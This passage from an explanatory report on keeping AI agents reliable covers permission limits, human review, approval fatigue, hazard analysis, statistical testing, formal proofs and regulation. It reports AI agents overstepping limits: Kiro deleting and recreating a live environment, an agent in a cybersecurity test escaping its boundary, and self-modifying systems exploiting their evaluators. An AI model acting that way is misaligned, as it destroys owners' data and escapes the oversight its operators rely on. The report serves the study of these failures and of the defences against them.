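Availability does not measure how much harm a failure does. If Knight's 45 minutes were counted as downtime in a year of about 1,640 trading hours, availability would still be 99.95%. The formula also leaves out lost data. PocketOS's customers were operating again once it had restored the old backup, but three months of bookings were missing. An owner should therefore set a separate limit on how much recent data the system may lose, and make backups at least that often.

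### The cost of tight limits

Every limit also stops some useful work. After Replit separated its databases, developers had to move their changes into the live system by hand, according to Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion*. An agent without internet access cannot look up the current instructions for a tool, so it may guess and make more mistakes. STRATUS cannot make a repair that requires an irreversible step, even if the repair would work.

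The owner can compare these costs with the losses they prevent. A wrong refund of $100,000 once in 100 days costs an average of $1,000 a day. Suppose 50 of the agent's 1,000 daily refunds exceed $500, and a clerk's review costs $5. The $500 limit then costs $250 a day, which is worthwhile if the clerk usually catches the mistake. Lowering the limit to $50 might send the clerk another 350 refunds a day, adding $1,750 to the daily cost. If wrong refunds between $50 and $500 total only $200 a day, the lower limit costs far more than it saves.

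Limits that are too inconvenient also encourage people to bypass them. A developer whose agent keeps stopping for lack of permission may give it a token for the whole account. Railway says that the easiest path through its old set-up process produced a token with more access than the job required. Safe permissions therefore have to be the easiest to set up.

An owner can often give an agent more freedom by having it work in a disposable copy of the system, with invented customer records and no connection to the live system. The agent can delete anything there without asking, and the owner needs strict limits only at the point where finished work moves into the live system.

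## People as the last safeguard

Many of the defences described so far end with a person. The refund agent passes doubtful claims to a clerk, a monitor's alarm goes to an engineer, and a fallback mode gives staff time to step in. A person can approve an action before it takes effect, supervise the agent while it works, or take over when it fails. Each job has its own requirements:

| | Approve a refund | Supervise the agent | Take over from it |
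|---|---|---|---|
| Time | A minute or two before the payment | Steady attention, or alarms that attract it | Enough to work out what has happened |
| Information | The claim, the order, the amount and the recipient | What the agent is doing and what it should be doing | Which payments went out and which are waiting |
| Skill | Knowing the refund policy | Recognising an unusual pattern | Processing refunds by hand |
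| Authority | To refuse | To stop the agent | To run the service without it |

The check can fail if any one of these is missing. Nobody at PocketOS had time to stop a nine-second deletion. Knight Capital's staff had 45 minutes but no clear guidance on when to disconnect. Authority matters among AI agents too, which is partly why naming a safety lead helped the agent teams described earlier.

### How much people can review

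Suppose a company's 20 agents each propose 100 actions a day, and a person needs two minutes to review each action. Reviewing all 2,000 actions takes about 67 hours a day. If each reviewer can concentrate for six hours a day, the company needs about eleven of them. A single reviewer working an eight-hour day would have 14 seconds per action. If there are too few reviewers, a backlog builds up, as happened with Waymo's remote confirmations during the San Francisco power cut.

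Reviewing only the irreversible actions can make the job manageable. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined nearly a million tool calls by its customers' agents and classed only 0.8% as irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, the company would have 16 actions a day to review, which would take less than three hours at ten minutes each.

The 0.8% figure does not apply everywhere. Nearly half of the tool calls came from software engineering, where a programmer can usually reverse an edit, and an AI model classified the calls with limited knowledge of each customer's system. If a tenth of the company's 2,000 actions were payments, it would have 200 to review.

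### Approval fatigue

People who see many approval requests often stop reading them closely, which is called *approval fatigue*. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users of its coding agent accepted 93% of permission requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) later put the figure at 97%. A high acceptance rate does not prove carelessness, because most of the commands were probably harmless.

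An experiment in the later post gives better evidence. A research company hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's classifier, which can block an action without asking anyone, stopped 89% of the same commands.

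The testers added little to the classifier's protection. They caught only six of the 116 commands that it missed, so using both would have raised detection from 89.0% to 89.6%. However, they worked in a practice environment where mistakes had no consequences for them, and people protecting their own database would probably be more careful. Anthropic was also evaluating its own product. The testers who got through 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest, in which case fatigue explains only part of the fall.

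In an earlier test on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, the classifier missed 17%. In the cases it missed, it had usually identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. A user who reads the approval request could catch this error because they know what they meant. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

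Experienced users tend to supervise an agent as it works instead of approving each action. In Anthropic's study of autonomy, new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic plausibly takes this as a sign of active monitoring, but users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%) or because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). These figures do not measure how often people stopped a harmful action in time.

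### When output doubles

A company can also fall behind on reviews because its own staff produce more with AI. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers at a software company that had set out to double their output, measured in *pull requests* (proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews). Ten months later, the number of pull requests per active developer had risen to 2.09 times its earlier level and the total to 3.1 times, while the number of reviewers had risen to only 1.5 times.

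| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated review | 19% | 84% |

These figures imply that the number of changes that people reviewed with comments rose by about two-thirds. But the number of changes that no person reviewed rose roughly ninefold, and each reviewer approved about twice as many changes without comment.

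The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. The automated reviewers may have caught what the lost human reviews would have caught, or those human reviews may have been catching little. The study by He and colleagues does not rule out hidden defects or code that will be harder to maintain, and it covered only one company, which was unusually keen on AI.

Open-source AI projects show a similar pattern. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), people reviewed about 80% of changes that showed no trace of AI, but less than 30% of changes from developers who run fleets of agents. In early 2024, before such agents were in use, people reviewed only about 50% of those developers' changes, so the developers' habits explain part of the difference. Automated reviewers may not make it easier for people to keep up. In a survey for *Level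 Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), developers who used AI to help with reviews did not report less difficulty in keeping up.

### Automation bias and loss of skill

Human checks can fail even when people have enough time. Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that automation leaves people with the hardest work and the least practice at it. Designers automate the tasks they understand and leave the rest to the operator. The operator then has to take over when something has gone wrong, which requires more skill than usual, but that skill has faded over months of little use.

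The operator also lacks a feel for the current situation. Bainbridge noted that people who controlled industrial plants by hand would sometimes arrive 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to see how the process was running. An operator responding to an alarm does not have that time. Operators cannot realistically watch continuously instead, because even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens.

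People may also accept a machine's answer too readily, a tendency called *automation bias*. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which the accuracy of 27 radiologists fell from about 80% to between 20% and 46%, depending on experience, when the AI's suggestion was wrong. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, cites a simulation with 223 health professionals in which correct AI advice greatly improved decisions, but wrong advice made them less accurate than they were with no advice.

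Evidence that people lose skill is more mixed. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. The study covered only examinations done without AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 examinations in the three months before AI was introduced and in 22.4% of 648 examinations in the three months after.

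The study compared results before and after the centres introduced AI, so something other than AI may have caused the decline. The later patients were slightly younger and included more men. The researchers adjusted for age and sex, but other differences may remain. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, notes that the study did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which can strongly affect what they find. The centres switched the AI on and off by date, so the doctors still practised without it. If AI caused the decline, a change in how they searched seems a likelier explanation than lack of practice.

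A later Norwegian trial did not find the same effect. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of AI use. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before they used AI and 27.2% afterwards, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Less experienced doctors found such polyps more often while using AI, but showed no clear gain or loss afterwards.

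The two studies conflict less than their headline findings suggest. The Norwegian results for experienced doctors are compatible with a fall of up to about five percentage points, and the Polish results with a fall of less than two. Neither study tested Bainbridge's longer-term worry that operators who learned the job by hand would eventually be replaced by a generation that had not.

### The Kiro outage

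In mid-December 2025, an Amazon Web Services (AWS) tool that customers use to track their cloud spending stopped working in one of the company's two regions in mainland China, reportedly for 13 hours. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises the Financial Times report that made the case public. Four people familiar with the matter said engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes, and it had decided to delete and recreate the environment. Kiro had the same permissions as the engineer using it, and the engineer did not need the second person's approval that AWS normally requires.

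Amazon rejected this account. It called the interruption a user error caused by misconfigured access controls, and said it could have happened with any developer tool or a manual action. The company said that the engineer had broader permissions than expected and that Kiro asks for authorisation by default. It also said it had received no customer inquiries about the interruption, and denied the newspaper's report of a second AWS outage involving AI.

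| | Employees' account | Amazon's account |
|---|---|---|
| Main cause | Engineers let the agent take a destructive step unchecked | An engineer's role allowed too much |
| Prevention | A person approves destructive steps, and agents get fewer permissions than their users | Correct permissions for everyone, whatever tool they use |
| Remaining weakness | The person may approve without reading | The agent can still misuse permissions it is supposed to have |

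The accounts are largely compatible. The agent chose to delete the environment, and its permissions allowed it to do so. Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have deleted the environment, but that does not show that a person would have. The company said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. Checking this would require the number of changes and mistakes made with and without AI.

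Amazon's remedy fits both explanations. In a statement reproduced in Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, the company said it had added safeguards, including mandatory peer review for access to live systems.

Human approval would have helped less in a later incident in Amazon's retail business, because a person was already making the decision, but with bad information. Amazon's explanation, quoted in Fortune (2026), was that an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an agent had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon added that its systems had let the error spread further than they should have, which is a failure of containment.

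### Making human checks more effective

Reviewing fewer actions is the best-supported improvement, because people can review only a limited number carefully. Claude Code users also rejected 39% of the plans that the agent presented, compared with 3% of its individual requests. This suggests that people pay more attention to a few substantial decisions than to many small requests, although they may reject a plan because they dislike the approach rather than because they see a danger.

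However, nobody sees an action that the filter wrongly passes, so the owner should also have a person review a small random sample of the actions it passes. There is less evidence for sending *unusual* actions to a person, since a harmful action can look routine.

An owner can also measure the reviewers' performance by adding harmless test cases to their queue, much as Anthropic did in its experiment. Bainbridge warned against keeping operators alert by making the automatic system fail more often, because the operators would stop trusting it. The test cases should therefore appear only on the review screen, and staff should know that the owner uses them.

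A readable preview shows what an action will change. For the refund agent, it might show the amount, the original price, the recipient's account and whether that account has changed since the purchase. The evidence for previews is indirect. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify, which supports showing facts they can check. The review also reports that the AI's explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong answers. The preview should therefore take its facts from the payment records rather than from the agent's description.

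Requiring a second person's approval helps if that person checks independently. If each reviewer caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, as in Anthropic's experiment, two independent reviewers would catch about 25%, for twice the work. They would catch fewer if the second assumed the first had checked. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* reports that Amazon's junior and mid-level engineers now need a senior colleague's approval for AI-assisted changes. Amazon has published no results, and the rule could overload senior engineers. He et al. recommend planning review capacity as carefully as output, and deciding in advance which changes may go ahead without human review.

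Drills prepare people to take over. Bainbridge suggested that operators briefly control the process by hand in every shift, or practise on a simulator if that is impractical. A simulator cannot reproduce faults that nobody has thought of, so training should also cover general ways to diagnose problems. Refund clerks might process claims without the agent for an hour each week, and occasionally practise cancelling its access and identifying which payments have gone out.

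The case for drills rests mainly on reasoning and on older research in industrial plants. The Polish study is a reason for caution, because detection fell even though the doctors regularly worked without AI. Some processes can fail within seconds, too fast for drills to help. Bainbridge considered a reliable automatic response necessary for these at any cost. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the process.

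## Hazard analysis, proof of rarity and learning from incidents

Drills and payment limits protect mainly against failures that somebody has anticipated, so engineers search for possible failures before a system goes into use. They then need evidence of how rare the remaining failures are, and a way to learn from those that happen.

### Failure modes and effects analysis

*Failure modes and effects analysis* (FMEA) starts from the parts of a system. For each part, engineers list the ways it can fail and work out how each failure would affect the rest of the system. *From nuclear safety to LLM security* (2025) therefore classes it as a bottom-up method. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026) cites a 1980 US military procedure for FMEA.

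Many versions score each failure from 1 to 10 on three scales and multiply the results:

risk priority number = severity × occurrence × difficulty of detection

One row for the refund agent might look like this, with illustrative scores:

| Entry | Refund agent |
|---|---|
| Function | Enter the amount of a refund |
| Failure mode | A refund of $1,000 goes out as $100,000 |
| Cause | The order record gives the amount in cents, and the payment software expects dollars |
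| Effect | The customer receives 100 times the right amount and may not return it |
| Existing check | An hourly comparison of payments with orders |
| Scores | Severity 9, occurrence 2, detection 7: total 126 |
| New controls | Block any refund above the purchase price, and send any above $500 to a clerk |
| Scores afterwards | Severity 3, occurrence 2, detection 2: total 12 |

The occurrence score stays at 2 because the new controls do not make the agent more accurate. Severity falls because unapproved payments can no longer exceed $500. The cause in this row is a mismatch between data formats, the most common kind of fault in the bug records that Shah, Morovati and colleagues examined.

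Multiplying the scores can mislead, because a catastrophic failure that almost never happens (10 × 1 × 5) gets the same total as a trivial one that happens all the time (1 × 10 × 5). An owner should therefore look at every row with a high severity score, whatever its total.

Pan and colleagues adapt the method to AI by assigning each failure mode to one or more of four levels: a technical component, the agent's working loop, its behavior, or the network and governance around it. For unsafe actions, their table lists ambiguous instructions, excessive permissions, a mistaken target and the lack of a rollback as typical causes. A single incident can involve all four levels. In the cybersecurity-test incidents, for example, the agent found a route to the internet, kept going past the intended boundary, and affected real systems, all under weak oversight. Analysts who looked only at the technical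 component would have recommended only closing the route.

### Finding accidents in which nothing breaks

Some accidents happen although every part does what its designers intended. *Systems-theoretic process analysis* (STPA) looks for these by starting from the harm and working back through the commands that could lead to it. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, sets out four stages:

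1. Decide which losses to avoid, and which *hazards*, or states of the system, could lead to them in the worst conditions.
2. Draw the control structure, which shows who or what gives commands to each part of the system and what information comes back. A controller can be a person, a program or an AI agent.
3. Ask how each command could become unsafe.
4. Work out what could cause each unsafe command.

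The third stage uses the same four questions for every command. In the refund system, one command is a clerk's approval of a payment above $500:

| How the approval could be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| The clerk does not give it | A customer with a valid claim goes without the money |
| The clerk gives it and it causes harm | The clerk approves a fraudulent claim |
| It comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order | The clerk approves before the warehouse has opened the parcel |
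| It lasts too long or ends too soon | An approval from Monday still releases money on Thursday, after the claim has changed |

The last row leads to a failure that a list of components could easily miss. A clerk approves a $5,000 refund at 10:00. At 10:05, a message that appears to come from the customer gives a new bank account, and the agent updates the claim. At 10:10, the payment software sends the money to a thief because the claim is still marked as approved. The clerk checked the claim correctly, the agent followed its instructions, and the software paid only what a person had approved. The remedy is to tie each approval to one amount and one account, so that changing either cancels the approval.

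The question about timing would also have been worth asking about Waymo's remote confirmations, because a car still blocks the street if the correct answer arrives ten minutes late.

Evidence that STPA finds more than other methods is encouraging but limited. Mylius reports that in a pilot at Google, two engineers working part-time for five months found defects, and that fixing these early would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. That judgement was made when the engineers already knew which incidents had happened.

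Researchers have only recently applied STPA to frontier AI, the most capable models. Mylius applied it to a company that uses an agent of unknown trustworthiness for its research. For the simple command to shut the agent down, Mylius identified four unsafe cases: staff may fail to give it, give it without need, give it too late, or keep the agent off for too long. The paper also cites Ayvali (2025), who applied STPA to the wider process of developing AI. AI companies' published safety frameworks mention workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts but describe no systematic way to identify hazards.

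Mylius concludes that STPA can find causes that unstructured analysis may miss, although one worked scenario cannot show how often it would. The method also depends on the diagram from the second stage. If the diagram omits the route by which customers change their bank details, analysts will not consider what happens when customers use it. STPA gives no probabilities, so an owner still needs other evidence of how often a failure will occur.

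### How much testing shows that a failure is rare

Suppose an agent completes n independent trials without a failure. Its true failure rate could still be above zero, because an agent that fails with probability p has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of getting through all n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. The table applies it to the refund agent at 1,000 refunds a day.

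| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Time at 1,000 a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 7 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 1 month |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 10 months |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 8 years |

The $100,000 mistake from the first section happens once in 100 days, or once in 100,000 refunds. Ruling out even that rate takes 300 days without the mistake, and the count restarts whenever the agent changes.

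The agent needs a failure rate well below the target to have a good chance of passing. If its true failure rate is exactly 1 in 10,000, it has only a 5% chance of completing 30,000 trials without a failure. At 1 in 100,000, its chance is still only 74%. A single failure in 30,000 trials raises the upper bound on the failure rate to about 1 in 6,300.

The trials must be independent and typical of real use. Running the same 100 claims 300 times each also gives 30,000 trials, but many agents fail consistently on particular tasks. For such failures, the owner has tested only 100 claims, so the upper bound is 3%.

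### The limits of statistical evidence

Designers of life-critical systems, such as the flight controls of an airliner, often aim for no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, showing this would take 3 billion hours of operation without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Running a thousand identical machines at once would still take about 340 years.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli conclude that statistical methods cannot establish the very low failure rates that life-critical systems require, either for ordinary software or for software with built-in redundancy. A *reliability growth model*, which projects future reliability from the failures that engineers have found and fixed so far, also needs too much testing. Engineers could instead combine several programs and multiply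 their failure rates, but this assumes that the programs fail independently, which the experiment by Knight and Leveson gives strong reason to doubt.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in 1993 by asking what a rational person should believe after a clean test. If that person starts with almost no information about the failure rate, then after t hours without a failure:

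probability of no failure in the next s hours = t / (t + s)

If testing is the only evidence, a system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has only a 50% chance of running another 1,000 without failure, and a 99% chance of running another 10. Strong evidence of other kinds, such as the quality of the design, could justify more confidence. But to believe after a year of testing that a system fails only once per billion hours, someone must have been almost convinced of it before the test began. Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* calls the reliability levels that people can claim with scientific justification "relatively modest".

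A modest claim about an AI's failure rate can still be useful when other safeguards limit the harm. A month of refunds without a failure supports the claim that at most 1 in 10,000 will fail. If software caps each payment at $500, failures at that rate would cost at most five cents per refund on average. An aircraft's safety can depend on a verified fallback controller instead of the AI's failure rate.

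Testing can also concentrate on the most dangerous cases. If dangerous errors can occur only in refunds that involve a currency conversion, and these make up 1% of claims, 300 trials of such refunds without a dangerous error put their failure rate below 1%. The rate across all claims is then below 1 in 10,000, and showing this takes a hundredth of the trials that testing claims at random would need. This works only if the owner is right that the other 99% are safe, for example because software blocks any payment above the purchase price.

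In a related approach, which Pan and colleagues call *accelerated testing*, engineers run more task cycles, feed in harder or corrupted inputs, or impose conditions such as tool faults. These tests reveal weaknesses quickly, but to estimate the failure rate in ordinary use from the rate under stress, the owner has to know how common the stressful conditions are.

### Counting failures on the road

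Field records can supply far more exposure than a test, but they need careful analysis. Pan and colleagues reanalysed the 479 disengagements by four companies in the Californian self-driving tests described in the first section to see whether the cars had improved between December 2017 and November 2019.

A monthly count alone cannot answer this. If a company doubles its mileage while its cars stay the same, it should expect twice as many disengagements. The model therefore multiplies each month's mileage by a rate that can rise or fall over time:

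expected disengagements in month t = miles × exp(α + βt)

Here α sets the company's starting rate and β is the trend. A negative β means fewer disengagements per mile.

The Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts, assumes that the variance equals the average. Real counts often vary more, perhaps because the cars moved to harder routes or because one problem caused a cluster of events. Waymo's counts had about 2.03 times the expected variance. This raises the standard error of the trend, β, by a factor of √2.03, or about 1.4, from 0.011 to 0.016.

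| Company | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles | Monthly change in rate | 95% range of the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 | −2.1% | −5% to +1% |
| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 | −7.0% | −9% to −5% |
| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 | −13.6% | −20% to −6% |
| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 | +0.8% | −4% to +5% |

Cruise and Pony AI clearly improved by this measure. Waymo's apparent improvement could be chance, and Pan and colleagues recommend that a company in its position keep monitoring and not report progress. But the data are compatible with a real fall of 2.1% a month in Waymo's disengagement rate, which would add up to about 40% over two years. Waymo also had the lowest rate of the four over the whole period.

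The correction widens the error margin without explaining the extra variation. The analysis also combines data from all of a company's cars, although some may have performed much worse than others. Pan and colleagues warn against adding crashes to the same count, since crashes are rarer and more severe.

Crash rates are closer to what the public cares about. Waymo's researchers compared the crash rate over 56.7 million miles without a human driver, up to January 2025, with estimated rates for human drivers in the same areas, and found 85% fewer crashes involving a serious injury or worse. This is much stronger evidence of safety than the disengagement figures because it measures harm per mile. But Waymo carried out the comparison itself, the result depends on whether the human estimates are fair, and both the software and the service areas have changed since.

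Deaths are even harder to compare. American roads have about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles driven, so 56.7 million miles of average driving would be expected to produce fewer than one. By the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive about 250 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate was below the American average.

### Where proof can replace testing

A mathematical proof can cover every possible input, which no amount of testing can do. Until recently, a proof about real software took experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) described a project with the verification company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries.

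The researchers started from existing *fuzz tests*, which feed a program large numbers of automatically generated inputs to see whether any causes a crash. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), they turned each test into a formal statement that, for any input under 64 megabytes, the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. Claude wrote the proofs, and a conventional program called Rocq checked them. The work took a few weeks.

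The proofs run to about 180 million lines (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*), which is more than any person could review, but people don't need to review them. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, explains that it doesn't matter if a model invents nonsense, because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again. The checker is small enough for people to verify. The unreliable component can therefore propose anything, provided that nothing takes effect until a reliable one has accepted it.

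Trying to prove the programs correct also exposed errors. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzz testing had missed. One, in libexpat, a widely used library for reading structured text, let certain inputs overflow the memory set aside for them.

The guarantee covers only 239 entry points, the places where the fuzz tests call the libraries, and not every function. It applies only to programs compiled for RISC-V, a type of processor, and running one thread at a time with a fixed amount of memory. A version for another processor would need its own proof. EconoTimes adds that Anthropic is publishing specifications for some targets that it could not prove, so the 123 libraries include only those for which the proof succeeded.

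A program can also satisfy its specification and still do the wrong thing. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part becomes writing the specification and choosing the assumptions. Their employer sells verification services, but the point is sound. Suppose engineers prove that the refund checkpoint never pays a number larger than the one on the original order. If they forgot to specify the currency, the checkpoint could repay a 10,000-yen order with 10,000 dollars.

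If the specification is correct, a proof about the checkpoint could establish that no sequence of requests from the agent can release more than $5,000 in an hour. The limit would hold for every future model, however badly it behaved, as long as the agent had no other route to the money.

Evidence about the model's own judgement still has to come from tests and use, because nobody can formally define a credible account of a damaged jacket.

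### Combining the evidence in a safety case

A *safety case* is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Pan and colleagues recommend writing a similar document, a reliability case, before giving a system more autonomy. With their headings, one for the refund agent might read:

| Element | Refund agent |
|---|---|
| Intended function | Decide refund claims and pay the valid ones |
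| Operational envelope | Two currencies, one version of the payment software, a supervisor on duty |
| Definition of failure | A wrong amount or recipient, or access to another customer's records |
| Measures | Wrong payments per 10,000 refunds, and money lost per refund |
| Evidence | 30,000 clean trials on varied claims, and a proof that the checkpoint enforces its limits |
| Monitoring | A drift alarm, and a daily comparison of payments with orders |
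| Limits and renewal | No evidence for other currencies; test again after any change to the model, instructions or tools |

The table makes gaps visible. For example, the definition of failure here includes access to other customers' records, but nothing in the evidence row addresses it.

A safety case can be no more complete than its list of hazards. Mylius argues that without a systematic search for hazards, nobody can be highly confident that the case covers every significant risk. The people who write the case usually want to deploy the system, so someone without that interest should review it for missing hazards.

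Pan and colleagues advise starting with tasks that a person confirms, such as finding records of similar failures. Irreversible actions should require separate approval until the controls have worked in the field.

### Failure reporting as a loop

Field experience improves a system only if someone acts on it. In a *failure reporting, analysis and corrective action system* (FRACAS), staff record each failure, find its cause and make a correction. They then use new failure records to check whether the failures have become rarer and to decide what to fix next.

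Waymo had records of the trouble with its emergency hotline in June 2025 but did not resolve it, and the same weakness contributed to the delays that December. Knight Capital did not even register a problem, because nobody treated its 97 emails as reports of a failure.

For AI, a correction may mean retraining a model, changing its instructions, narrowing its permissions or tightening a limit. Pan and colleagues treat every such change as a repair whose effect the owner should measure. Suppose the refund agent sends 12 payments in the wrong currency over 40,000 refunds, and after the owner rewrites its instructions, it sends four more over the next 20,000. The error rate has fallen by a third, from 3 to 2 per 10,000, although the count has fallen by two-thirds because the second period had half as many refunds. If the new instructions had no effect, a drop in the rate at least this large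 would still happen about one time in three.

If the agent instead made no such mistake in its next 10,000 refunds, that would be much better evidence that the correction worked. At the old rate, it would process that many refunds without such a mistake only 5% of the time. Ten days of records can therefore be enough, provided that someone counts the refunds as well as the mistakes.

Learning from incidents is harder when a system modifies itself. Pan and colleagues propose treating each change the system keeps as a repair with its own version number, testing it independently, and having a person confirm important changes. Otherwise, nobody can tell which change caused a later failure, and a higher score may only mean that the system has learned to exploit its evaluator.

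### Why incident registries cannot give rates

Several projects collect reports of AI failures from many companies, which helps people learn how agents fail. For example, a company owner who reads about the PocketOS deletion can check whether any old token in the company's files could delete live data.

They cannot show how often agents fail. Imagine a registry with 40 accidental deletions by one coding agent and 10 by another:

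| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Deletions in the registry | 40 | 10 |
| Tasks completed | 40 million | 1 million |
| Reported deletions per million tasks | 1 | 10 |

The second row shows that Agent B's rate of reported deletions is ten times Agent A's, although the first row alone makes Agent A look four times as dangerous. Most registries lack the data in the second row. Even with those data, the comparison would be fair only if users of both agents reported the same share of deletions. A famous company's failures get more press coverage, and a firm that investigates its incidents thoroughly will find more to report.

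Pan and colleagues conclude that a registry of agent incidents is useful for finding similar cases but not for estimating failure rates. They call for a field repository that links each failure to the amount of use, the software version, the tools and permissions involved, the severity and the correction. Companies have reasons to resist, since such records can reveal how many customers they have and how their products work. But such reporting is possible, since California's self-driving records include mileage, which lets outsiders calculate rates.

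### Standards and legal duties

Older safety standards deal with systems whose failures are too rare to measure. The best known is IEC 61508. Ladkin (2011), in *Functional Safety of Software-Based Critical Systems*, writes that it generally covers everything except avionics and medical equipment, and that its approach is to quantify risk and reduce it until it is acceptable. The standard sets four *safety integrity levels*. For a safety function in continuous use, the lowest level requires fewer than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, and the highest requires fewer than one in 100 million.

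By the rule of three, a system would have to run for 34 years without a failure to demonstrate the lowest level through operation alone, and for 34,000 years to demonstrate the highest. The standard therefore also specifies how engineers should design, build and check the software. Much of that guidance assumes people can inspect the program's logic, which is difficult with a large language model. An owner is more likely to meet a demanding level by assigning the safety function to simple software outside the model.

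In August 2026, the US standards agency NIST published a draft method for testing AI, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems*. (TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation.) An organisation using the method states its objectives, designs tests for its own circumstances, runs them, and examines the results critically. The draft sets no required failure rate, so two companies could follow it and accept very different risks. The comment period closed on 6 October. NIST is also preparing a separate outline on the same subject for standards bodies to develop.

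The European Union's AI Act legally requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or as safety components of machinery, to manage risks throughout the system's life, keep logs, allow for human oversight and report serious incidents. An ordinary refund agent would probably not count as high-risk. Most of these duties were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring and August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had separate duties, including incident reporting, since August 2025.

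In the United States, companies' duties depend more on the industry and the state. Federal regulators have required companies to report certain crashes of automated cars since 2021. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to publish their safety frameworks and to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days.
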